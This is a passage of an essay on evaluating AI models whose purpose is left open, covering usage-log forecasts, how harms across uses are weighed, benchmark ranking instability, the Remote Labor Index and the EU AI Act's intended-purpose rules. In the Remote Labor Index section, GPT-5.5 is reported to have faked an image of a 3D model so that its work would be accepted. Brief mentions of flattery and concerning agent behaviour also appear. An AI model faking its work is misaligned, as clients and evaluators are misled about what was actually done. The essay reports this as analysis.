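Validity requires this kind of evidence, but few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included similar evidence. Collecting it doesn't require a declared purpose, because the situations come from records of past use. It can validate forecasts only for the next model in the same product, with much the same users. Accurate forecasts for ChatGPT would not show that the method works for a hospital system or a coding agent.

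Another weakness of replayed conversations is that the earlier replies come from the old model, and the user was responding to those. If a new model grows more flattering over 20 messages, a tester who asks it for only the 21st reply may see little of that flattery.

### What the record of use leaves out

The OpenAI data came only from users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. For privacy and other reasons, the researchers also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, traffic from other companies' applications, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They acknowledge their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive matters, and an attack like the one in AISI's test is much more likely to come from an agent with tools than from a chatbot.

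Anthropic's published studies have had a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing private details, covered people who use the company's app but not businesses that build on its models. Those businesses may lack the app's safeguards, and the researchers found little published work on how many add their own.

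Even 1.3 million conversations are too few to rule out a rare harm. If a perfect grader found no cases in a random sample of that size, a service with ten million conversations a day could still produce about 23 cases daily. An imperfect grader makes this worse. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, the sample would contain about 13 real cases among about 1,300 false alarms, and people would have to review the flagged conversations while protecting users' privacy.

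Many harms also occur after the conversation ends. A log records a model's advice about a drug, but usually not whether the user took the drug or what happened next. To count harms and not just bad answers, a researcher would have to follow up with users or match the logs with other records, which raises further privacy problems.

Past conversations are least informative about new capabilities. People ask a model for things they think it can do, and they ask for more when a more capable one appears. Conversations with a model that could not run a long hacking operation therefore contain few serious attempts at one. Staged release reduces this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before deploying it widely as an agent inside the company, but the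 most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed.

Outside assessors have little access to any of this evidence. Strauss and colleagues describe the available usage data as old or too aggregated. They also classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation. An outsider checking a developer's forecast must usually rely on the developer for data on the outcome as well.

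When a company has published a model's weights, even the company lacks data on how the model is used, because people can run it privately without sending logs to the company or a regulator. An assessor could use traffic from a similar chatbot that a company hosts, which may be a fair substitute for everyday requests. But people who intend harm have good reason to prefer a model that nobody can monitor, so the substitute traffic is likely to be most misleading about them.

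## Combining results into one verdict when no use has priority

Even with complete data on every use of a model, someone would still have to combine the results into one judgement, because a company either releases a model or holds it back. The school board faced the same problem when it had to decide how much science a month of reading was worth. A declared purpose normally makes this much easier because it shows which results matter most.

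### Two models and three uses

Suppose people use two models for coding, health advice and companionship. Assessors know how many harms each model causes per 10,000 conversations, and all the harms are equally serious.

| Use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 8 |
| Health advice | 30 | 10 |
| Companionship | 5 | 8 |

A company that wants a coding assistant should prefer A, and a clinic that wants to answer patients' questions should prefer B. For a general chatbot, the better choice depends on how people use it. If 90% of conversations are about coding, 5% are for health advice and 5% are for companionship, A causes 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.65 harms per 10,000 conversations, while B causes 8.1. If the shares are 20% coding, 60% health advice and 20% companionship, A causes 19.2 and B causes 9.2.

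These averages come from the formula for expected harm, with the use shares as weights. With these rates, A causes less harm on average whenever health advice makes up less than about 13% of use, and B does whenever it makes up more than about 26%, however the rest is split between coding and companionship. Between those figures, the answer also depends on that split. An assessor may therefore need only rough data on use to tell which model has the lower average.

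Minimising average harm may still be the wrong goal. When coding dominates, choosing A over B spares programmers 6.3 harms per 10,000 conversations but causes one extra harm to people who want health advice. Someone could accept those figures and still think it unfair to triple the risk to people who want health advice in order to reduce the risk to programmers.

Treating all harms as equally serious also implicitly gives them equal weight. A bug that wastes someone's afternoon is much less serious than a wrong dose. If a harm from health advice counts more than about six and a half times as much as any other harm, B is better even when 90% of conversations are about coding. Declaring a use would leave fewer comparisons to make, though a clinic would still have to weigh a wrong dose against a needless trip to hospital.

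### Trying to avoid the choice

Weighting all uses equally is the most obvious way to avoid favouring any of them, but the result depends on how the assessor divides up the uses, and there is no neutral way to do that. With equal weights, A averages 12 harms and B about 8.7, so B wins. Suppose another assessor divides coding into writing, correcting and explaining code, and finds the same rates for all three. There are now five uses, and A wins with an average of 7.6 against 8.4, although nothing about the models or their users has changed.

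In his *Evaluation Thesaurus* (1991), Scriven similarly objected to adding up weighted scores because many minor criteria can outweigh a crucial one. He proposed sorting criteria into a few broad levels of importance, eliminating any candidate that fails on something essential, and comparing the rest without assuming that enough small merits add up to a large one. This method still requires someone to decide what is essential, and it may leave no clear winner, though Scriven considered that better than a precise total that nobody could defend.

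An assessor can also judge each model by its worst use. This favours B, which causes 10 harms in its worst use, while A causes 30. Burden and colleagues observe that safety evaluations often measure extremes, while benchmarks usually report averages. The worst case is a sensible guide when a single failure could be catastrophic, or when the developer has no idea who will use the model. For more ordinary harms, it can give strange results. A model that caused 29 harms in all three uses would rank above A, although it would be far worse for programmers and lonely people and hardly any better for patients.

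An assessor needs no weights if one model *dominates* another, meaning that it is at least as good in every use and better in at least one. A new model with rates of 1, 9 and 5 would dominate both A and B. The assessor could prefer it without knowing the use shares or how a coding harm compares with a medical one.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, and dominance becomes less likely as the list of uses grows. If two models were equally likely to win each use, and the results were independent, one of them would win all three uses a quarter of the time but all ten uses only about once in 500. Better training often improves a model in many uses at once, so real results are not independent and dominance is probably more common than this. Dominance also only ranks models, so the dominant model may still be too dangerous to release.

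The assessor could publish the table without a total. This works well when customers choose for themselves, since the clinic can read the row on health advice and ignore the others. A developer that owns both models could also see from the table, but not from a total, that sending health questions to B and everything else to A would be safer than using either model alone.

A developer with only one model has to decide whether to release it. It could set a standard for each use, as the school board did for reading gains and cost. With a limit of 15 harms per 10,000 conversations in any use, A fails and B passes, and the developer doesn't have to weigh coding against health advice. But a single limit for every use is hard to defend, for the same reason that chainsaws and toys need different standards. To set separate limits, the developer would have to make a judgement about each use.

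### Averaging over every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that needs no list of uses, because it covers every task a computer could simulate. They describe a task as an environment *e* that responds to a system's actions and gives it rewards. The score of a system *m* is

Υ(m) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(m,e)

where V(m,e) is the total reward that *m* can expect in *e*, scaled so that it never exceeds one. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and one that takes ten extra bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. The sum resembles the formula for expected harm, but its weights come from simplicity instead of use.

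Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. More seriously, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable choice of language can bring the score of any computable way of behaving close to the maximum. So someone still has to choose the weights by choosing the language. They also showed that no way of behaving dominates any other across all computable environments. Roughly, for anything a system might do, some environment rewards exactly that.

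Legg and Hutter's weights would suit a safety assessment badly, though they were meant for defining intelligence. Performance in a hospital ward would barely affect the score, because a ward takes far more bits to describe than a game of noughts and crosses. A system that was good at fraud could also earn high rewards.

People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorems* as proof that no system can be better than another in general. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search methods in 1997. The 1997 theorem covers methods that search a finite set for the best point and never try the same point twice. Any two such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of values to the points, with all assignments weighted equally.

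For example, suppose two programs see ten zeros and must predict the next digit. One predicts a zero and the other predicts a one. Exactly half of all sequences of zeros and ones that start with ten zeros continue with another zero, so if every sequence is equally likely, the programs are equally good.

But almost all of those sequences have no pattern, while the real world has patterns that make prediction possible. For example, anyone who has seen the sun rise every day should expect it to rise tomorrow. The theorems prove that a general ranking requires some assumption about which tasks are more likely or more important. They do not prove that this assumption has to be a declared purpose, or that one model cannot be better than another at nearly everything people want done.

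The same reasoning applies to harm. If every way of labelling actions as harmful or harmless counted equally, no model would be safer than any other, because any given action would be harmful under half of the labellings and harmless under the other half. But an assessor doesn't have to count them equally, and assuming only that poisoning people is bad already rules out half of them.

### Why overall rankings are unstable

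Real evaluations cover far fewer tasks than the theorems do, but their overall rankings can still depend on arbitrary choices. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank a model by how often it beats the others.

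When models are ranked by counting wins, adding a model can change how two others rank against each other, even though their own results on every task stay the same. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models and nine tasks. The first two models tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model joins, it loses to the second model on all nine tasks but to the first on only six, so the second model now leads by 19 wins to 16.

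The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the last century that this kind of trouble is hard to escape. When there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order, no method of combining the rankings into a consistent overall one can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
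- No single voter always decides the result.

The last condition is reasonable in an election, but an evaluator with a declared use may have good reason to break it. A hospital that wants a system for discharge letters can rank systems by its test of discharge letters alone. Without a declared use, it is hard to justify letting one test decide the ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so evaluators can avoid it if they have numbers that mean the same thing in every use. In the example of A and B, adding a third model would not change either average. The averages would still depend on the weights, and Zhang and Hardt's experiments show how much this can matter. They replaced some of the correct answers in a benchmark with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on the affected tasks, and searched for the mixture of correct and random answers that would change the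 ranking most. They could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, which combines mathematics, science and common sense, but only 11% on GLUE, whose language tasks are more alike.

Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant because they leave the order of the models on each task the same. But in an average, shrinking the differences between models on a task has the same effect as giving that task less weight, and a task's weight is relevant to the overall ranking. Zhang and Hardt also report the largest effect they could find, so ordinary changes would usually have less effect. The experiments suggest that an overall ranking depends more on its weights when the order of the models varies more from task to task. Such variation is likely in a benchmark for a general-purpose model, because the benchmark is meant to cover very different abilities.

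Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found similar problems when they compared models by several measures at once. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beat one of the others on two of the three measures, so a majority vote produced a circle with no winner. They searched through sets of three measures and found such circles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. When they ranked models by average position, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects.

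They also found that a majority vote gives a consistent ranking if the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the models on either side of it lower the further away they are. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them this pattern held for all 57 subjects.

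Evaluators can check for this pattern without a declared purpose, so it is a useful partial substitute for one. But a consistent ranking is not necessarily a good one. Each measure still gets one vote, so the length of an answer counts as much as its accuracy. In the earlier example, A wins in most uses because it causes less harm in coding and companionship, and the size of its failure in health advice makes no difference. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies several voting rules to benchmarks, states that there is no universal answer to how benchmarks should rank systems.

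### Profiles that predict performance

A profile of a model's abilities could be more useful than a ranking if it let people predict how well the model would do at their own tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built such profiles from 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. They then tested 15 models and took each model's ability on a scale to be roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

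A user can compare this profile with the demands of a new task. If the task requires level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however high its level in scientific knowledge. An average score cannot support such a prediction. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, but a user cannot tell from that figure which questions the model will get wrong, even if some are obviously much harder than others.

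Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on the kinds of task it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell much further on new benchmarks.

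These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to test a model before knowing its use, because the tester can measure general abilities now and a customer can supply the task later. But the predictions were less reliable on unfamiliar benchmarks, where they would be most useful, and the drop was largest for models that reason step by step, as the leading models now do. Few of the test questions also required a model to act over many steps. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper but does not show that the profiles predict behaviour in real use.

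The profiles' main limitation for safety is that they predict success rather than harm. They could help show that a model cannot carry out some step in a dangerous plan, but they would not show whether a capable model flatters users or attacks outsiders to finish a task. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for propensities, as Romero and colleagues have begun to do, but a user would still have to decide how much each propensity mattered.

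A high overall score is also a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for a particular job. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although this is only one employer's judgement of its own tasks.

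### Choosing tasks from paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from work that people have paid for. Its 240 projects are mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. People compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

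The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, with better tools and a larger budget for each project. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer version of that model as better at coding and reasoning, so the best score is probably higher now.

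The index uses paid work, which settles much that a general benchmark leaves open. Clients chose the tasks, so the researchers did not have to decide which abilities matter. Each project also has its own standard, set by the client's brief and the professional's work. The index therefore comes close to having 240 declared uses, one for each project, even though nobody has declared a purpose for the model.

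Agreeing on the tasks does not settle how much each project should count. The main score counts them all equally, but Mazeika and colleagues also add up what the professionals charged for the projects that each agent completed. In the original results, Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (five against four), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858). With so few successes, this is weak evidence about which model was better, but it shows that the choice of weights can reverse a ranking on the same tasks.

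The researchers also shaped the sample for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* by advertising separately for each eligible category of work, so the shares of different kinds of project need not match their shares of the market. They left out work that was hard to judge on their platform or required working with a client or a team, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The listed exclusions include customer service and tutoring, although people use chatbots heavily for similar purposes. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could replace a whole profession.

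A simpler scale could not easily replace the variety of projects. Researchers sometimes summarise a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The Center for AI Safety found that this does not work for these projects, because agents did no worse on those that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish some long jobs in minutes but fail at short ones, such as transcribing music.

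The centre also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It ranked the models almost correctly but credited GPT-5.5 with nearly three times its true success rate. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. An evaluator who wanted to know which agent was best could have relied on the AI judge, but it would have badly misled a client deciding whether to trust an agent with real work.

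A safety assessor could copy the method by sampling real conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast misbehaviour. Each conversation would count equally, so users would in effect choose the weights. For A and B, the average would depend on the actual mix of uses, and it could favour A even though A puts patients at three times the risk. Weighting conversations by what people pay would be harder to defend, because a poor person's injury would count for less than a rich company's lost afternoon of work. Fraud victims would not count at all, because they are not the ones using the model.

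## How regulators treat a system whose purpose is left open

A government can decide by law which uses of AI matter most, so that assessors do not have to choose all the weights themselves. The European Union did this in its AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and sets requirements for any system meant for one of them. Someone therefore has to establish what each system is for, which is difficult when its maker says it can help with almost anything.

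### What a declared purpose decides

The Act's term for a declared purpose is *intended purpose*. According to the European Commission's text of Article 3, this is the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales materials such as advertisements, and technical documentation. A use that the provider's engineers had in mind but that none of these materials state is not part of the intended purpose. The *provider* is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* is anyone who uses the system other than for personal, non-professional activity.

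CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces the concept of intended purpose to product safety law and says it does not suit systems like ChatGPT very well. The concept is easier to apply to a kettle, whose maker can say in one line what it is for.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a regulated product that an outside body has to check, or a safety component of such a product. In the second, its intended purpose includes a use listed in an annex to the AI Act. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring that denies people a loan as examples.

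For the listed uses, the Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it, and requiring a person to approve every decision does not by itself exempt it. The list is exhaustive and does not include companionship, so providing companionship does not make a chatbot high-risk, however much harm the chatbot does, unless the Commission later adds that use.

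Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but lawmakers need to list only the most worrying ones. The Act picks out uses where lawmakers expect h, in the formula for expected harm, to be high, and leaves out most of the others. Lawmakers can do this without data on how common each use is, but only for dangerous uses they have thought of.

Once a system is high-risk, its intended purpose also determines how the provider must test it. Under *Article 9*, in the Commission's consolidated text, the provider must identify the risks of using the system as intended and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand, as King recommends, and that suit the intended purpose. It must also consider whether, given that purpose, the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

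The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which fits Tyler's view of evaluation. But a system that achieves this purpose complies only if its remaining risk is also acceptable.

These requirements are manageable for a company that sells a CV-sorting tool. It could measure how often the tool rejects qualified applicants and compare the rates for men and women. If a general chatbot were high-risk because its purpose included every use on the list, its provider would need suitable measures and thresholds for exams, loans and border control as well.

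### When an open purpose includes high-risk uses

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because users can put them to a listed use. Under the twelfth paragraph of the Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials describe it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently rule those uses out. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

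A broad purpose therefore makes a system high-risk only if the provider has also failed to rule out the high-risk uses. Suppose a company advertises an assistant for every kind of office work. If the company never mentions hiring, the assistant's purpose includes hiring, and the assistant is high-risk even if no employer has used it to choose a candidate. If the company clearly excludes hiring in everything it publishes, the possibility of that use does not make the assistant high-risk.

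Now suppose the company excludes hiring in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager using the assistant to rank applicants. On the Commission's reading, the disclaimer fails because the company's own examples promote the use it claims to exclude. For the disclaimer to work, the company would have to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials, including its marketing.

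DLA Piper thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that the presumption may be hard to avoid. Many providers openly promote their products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The Commission thus treats an open purpose as very broad rather than missing. This seems fair, since a company that invites people to use its product for anything has little ground to object when they do. This approach settles which rules apply, but not how a provider could test one system for every listed use at once.

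A provider may also struggle to tell which answers make its system high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. In an example from the draft, reported in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system that writes a job description from qualifications a human has identified could be exempt, but one that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk. A chatbot could do either, depending on whether the manager's prompt includes the qualifications.

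Agents add a further difficulty because they can divide a task between them. One may collect job applications, another may summarise them and a third may book interviews. The draft treats linked parts as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking pieces. Someone still has to work out what the combination is for, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that this can be harder for general-purpose and agentic systems.

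The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also appear to still be in draft as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards. Regulators have therefore not yet had to decide whether to enforce these rules against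 a general chatbot.

### Who is responsible for a new purpose

Suppose the provider of the office assistant has excluded hiring everywhere, and a recruitment agency turns the assistant into a tool for ranking applicants. Under *Article 25*, in the Commission's consolidated text, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The agency would have to assess the risks and test the tool. The original company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

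This puts the duty on whoever knows the use, as those who insist on context would want. But the agency knows far less about the model than its developer does, so the Act requires the original provider to cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation.

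The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The company in the example has excluded hiring, so it may owe the agency nothing under this rule, not even the information it has about the model. The agency would then have a well-defined purpose but little information about the model.

Another rule in the same article reduces this problem. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including AI models, must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A developer that did not want its model used for hiring could presumably refuse to sign, and the agency would have to look for another model.

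If the original company had left the assistant's purpose open, the assistant would already have been high-risk on the Commission's reading. The agency would then not become the provider by changing the purpose, because that rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. It might still become the provider by putting its own name on the assistant or substantially modifying it. The original company therefore tends to keep responsibility when it leaves the purpose open, whereas excluding a use tends to pass responsibility to whoever adopts that use.

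Responsibility is less clear when a manager pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. DLA Piper thinks a user who puts a general system to a high-risk use may take on a provider's obligations, but this manager has not rebranded or rebuilt anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) allocates duties by principles that include control and foreseeability, which seem to conflict here. The manager controls whether a chatbot ranks the candidates, but the developer can foresee that many managers will use it this way.

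### Rules that need no declared purpose

The European Parliament's briefing explains that the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and the systems built on them according to the risks they pose. A model counts as general-purpose if it is competent at many different kinds of task, regardless of how its maker markets it.

The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. The article does not mention an intended purpose. It has applied since August 2025, and Mayer Brown notes that the Commission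 has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The EU could therefore enforce assessments based on potential harm more than a year before it can enforce those based on a declared use.

A company can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) to show that it meets these duties, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence that it does. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, the company identifies the systemic risks its model could pose and develops scenarios for each, much as Shevlane and colleagues proposed. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, lists four risks the company must always include: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must complete a full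 assessment before putting the model on the market.

The Code also requires companies to do open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The stated reason for this testing is to understand a systemic risk better, so it is narrower than a search for any effect. If testers found that a model flattered lonely users, the Code would require the company to act only if they showed that the flattery had some bearing on a systemic risk.

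Context still enters the assessment in several places. The Code covers models and not systems, but an assessment under it should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that companies may build the model into, and the computing resources available when the model runs. When a company reviews its safety framework, it must consider how people use its models now and how it expects people to use them over the next 12 months.

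Testing also depends on expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring testers to match their methods for drawing out a model's abilities to the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use context. A company can forecast both without declaring a purpose.

The Code specifies criteria in more detail than standards. Each company describes and justifies its own test of whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Companies therefore have a lot of freedom over the step the school board found so hard to defend, and they have an obvious interest in the result.

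The 2026 amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a rule that can apply without a declared purpose. Mayer Brown explains that the ban covers systems sold to produce such material and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The provider of a general image generator can break this rule even if it has never mentioned such images. Some providers may block more than the law forbids because, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, a model cannot determine whether the person shown consented.

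### The example of medical devices

General health advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a chatbot that gives it is likely to be high-risk mainly if it counts as a medical device. That depends first on medical device law, not on the Commission's reading of broad purposes. If the chatbot is a device that needs an outside check, all of the Act's high-risk requirements will apply to it from August 2028.

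Medical device law relied on stated purposes long before general-purpose AI existed. In the United States, federal law defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from labels, advertisements and other evidence. A program that stores photographs is not a device, but the same program may become one if its maker sells it for detecting skin cancer. The maker may then need the FDA's permission to sell it, and the intended use affects what evidence the maker has to provide.

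A general chatbot can give the same advice as a medical device even if its maker does not claim that it is one. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 could be led to give advice of a kind the FDA regulates. Both models readily did so in a range of clinical scenarios. The models are now old, and the study does not show that anyone came to harm. But it classified the models by what they did, as a goal-free evaluator would, and its results show how far that classification can differ from one based on their makers' claims.

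In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device requirements, provided that the clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption and said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that gives a clinician only one recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. If a chatbot for the general public avoids review, the more likely reason is that its maker does not claim that it diagnoses or treats anything.

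### Whose objective NIST asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes voluntary guidance that covers both meanings of purpose. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) addresses the purpose of the system by asking organisations to understand and document what the system is intended for and the settings in which they will deploy it. A hospital could do this in a paragraph, but the developer of a general-purpose model could offer only examples or a very broad statement.

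In its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, NIST asks evaluators to define the objective of an evaluation, meaning what they want to find out, before they choose a benchmark. They can do this even if the developer has not declared a use for the model, so this request is not evidence that an evaluation requires one.

### Too vague or too narrow

Being vague about a system's purpose has opposite effects under the two kinds of law. A company that says little about medicine tends to keep its chatbot out of the FDA's review, but on the Commission's reading, saying little about hiring would bring the chatbot under the high-risk rules. The Commission's approach seems better at discouraging vagueness, but it gives companies a reason to exclude high-risk uses instead.

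A company that excludes every use the EU AI Act lists as high-risk avoids that classification and the tests it requires. It may also avoid having to help a customer who later adopts one of those uses. If people use the system for hiring anyway, the company can call this misuse. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate foreseeable misuse, but only for systems already classified as high-risk. Whether Article 9 applies to a chatbot that ranks job applicants could therefore depend on how a few sentences in its documentation describe its intended purpose.

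A company that rules out using its system for hiring can no longer advertise it to human resources departments, which may be valuable customers. This probably discourages companies from excluding the most profitable uses, but it does little to stop them from excluding uses that would have earned them nothing.

A company can also declare a use that is slightly too narrow. It might describe a tool as summarising CVs and test only whether the summaries are accurate. But if recruiters read only the summaries, the tool largely decides who gets an interview. DLA Piper reports that the draft addresses this with a criterion of whether a tool "materially influences" a decision about someone, which depends on how the tool is used in practice as well as how its maker describes it.

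Rules based on capabilities avoid both incentives, since a company cannot change what its model can do by describing it differently. But these rules cover only systemic risks, and the unfair rejection of one applicant is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

Regulators could make exclusions more reliable by checking whether they work. The Commission's paragraph on broad purposes covers what a provider writes, but does not require the provider's system to refuse the excluded uses. An evaluator could give the office assistant 1,000 varied requests to rank job applicants and count how many it carries out. If it carries out 900, the company's written exclusion does little to prevent its use in hiring, and a regulator would have good reason to treat hiring as one of the assistant's uses.
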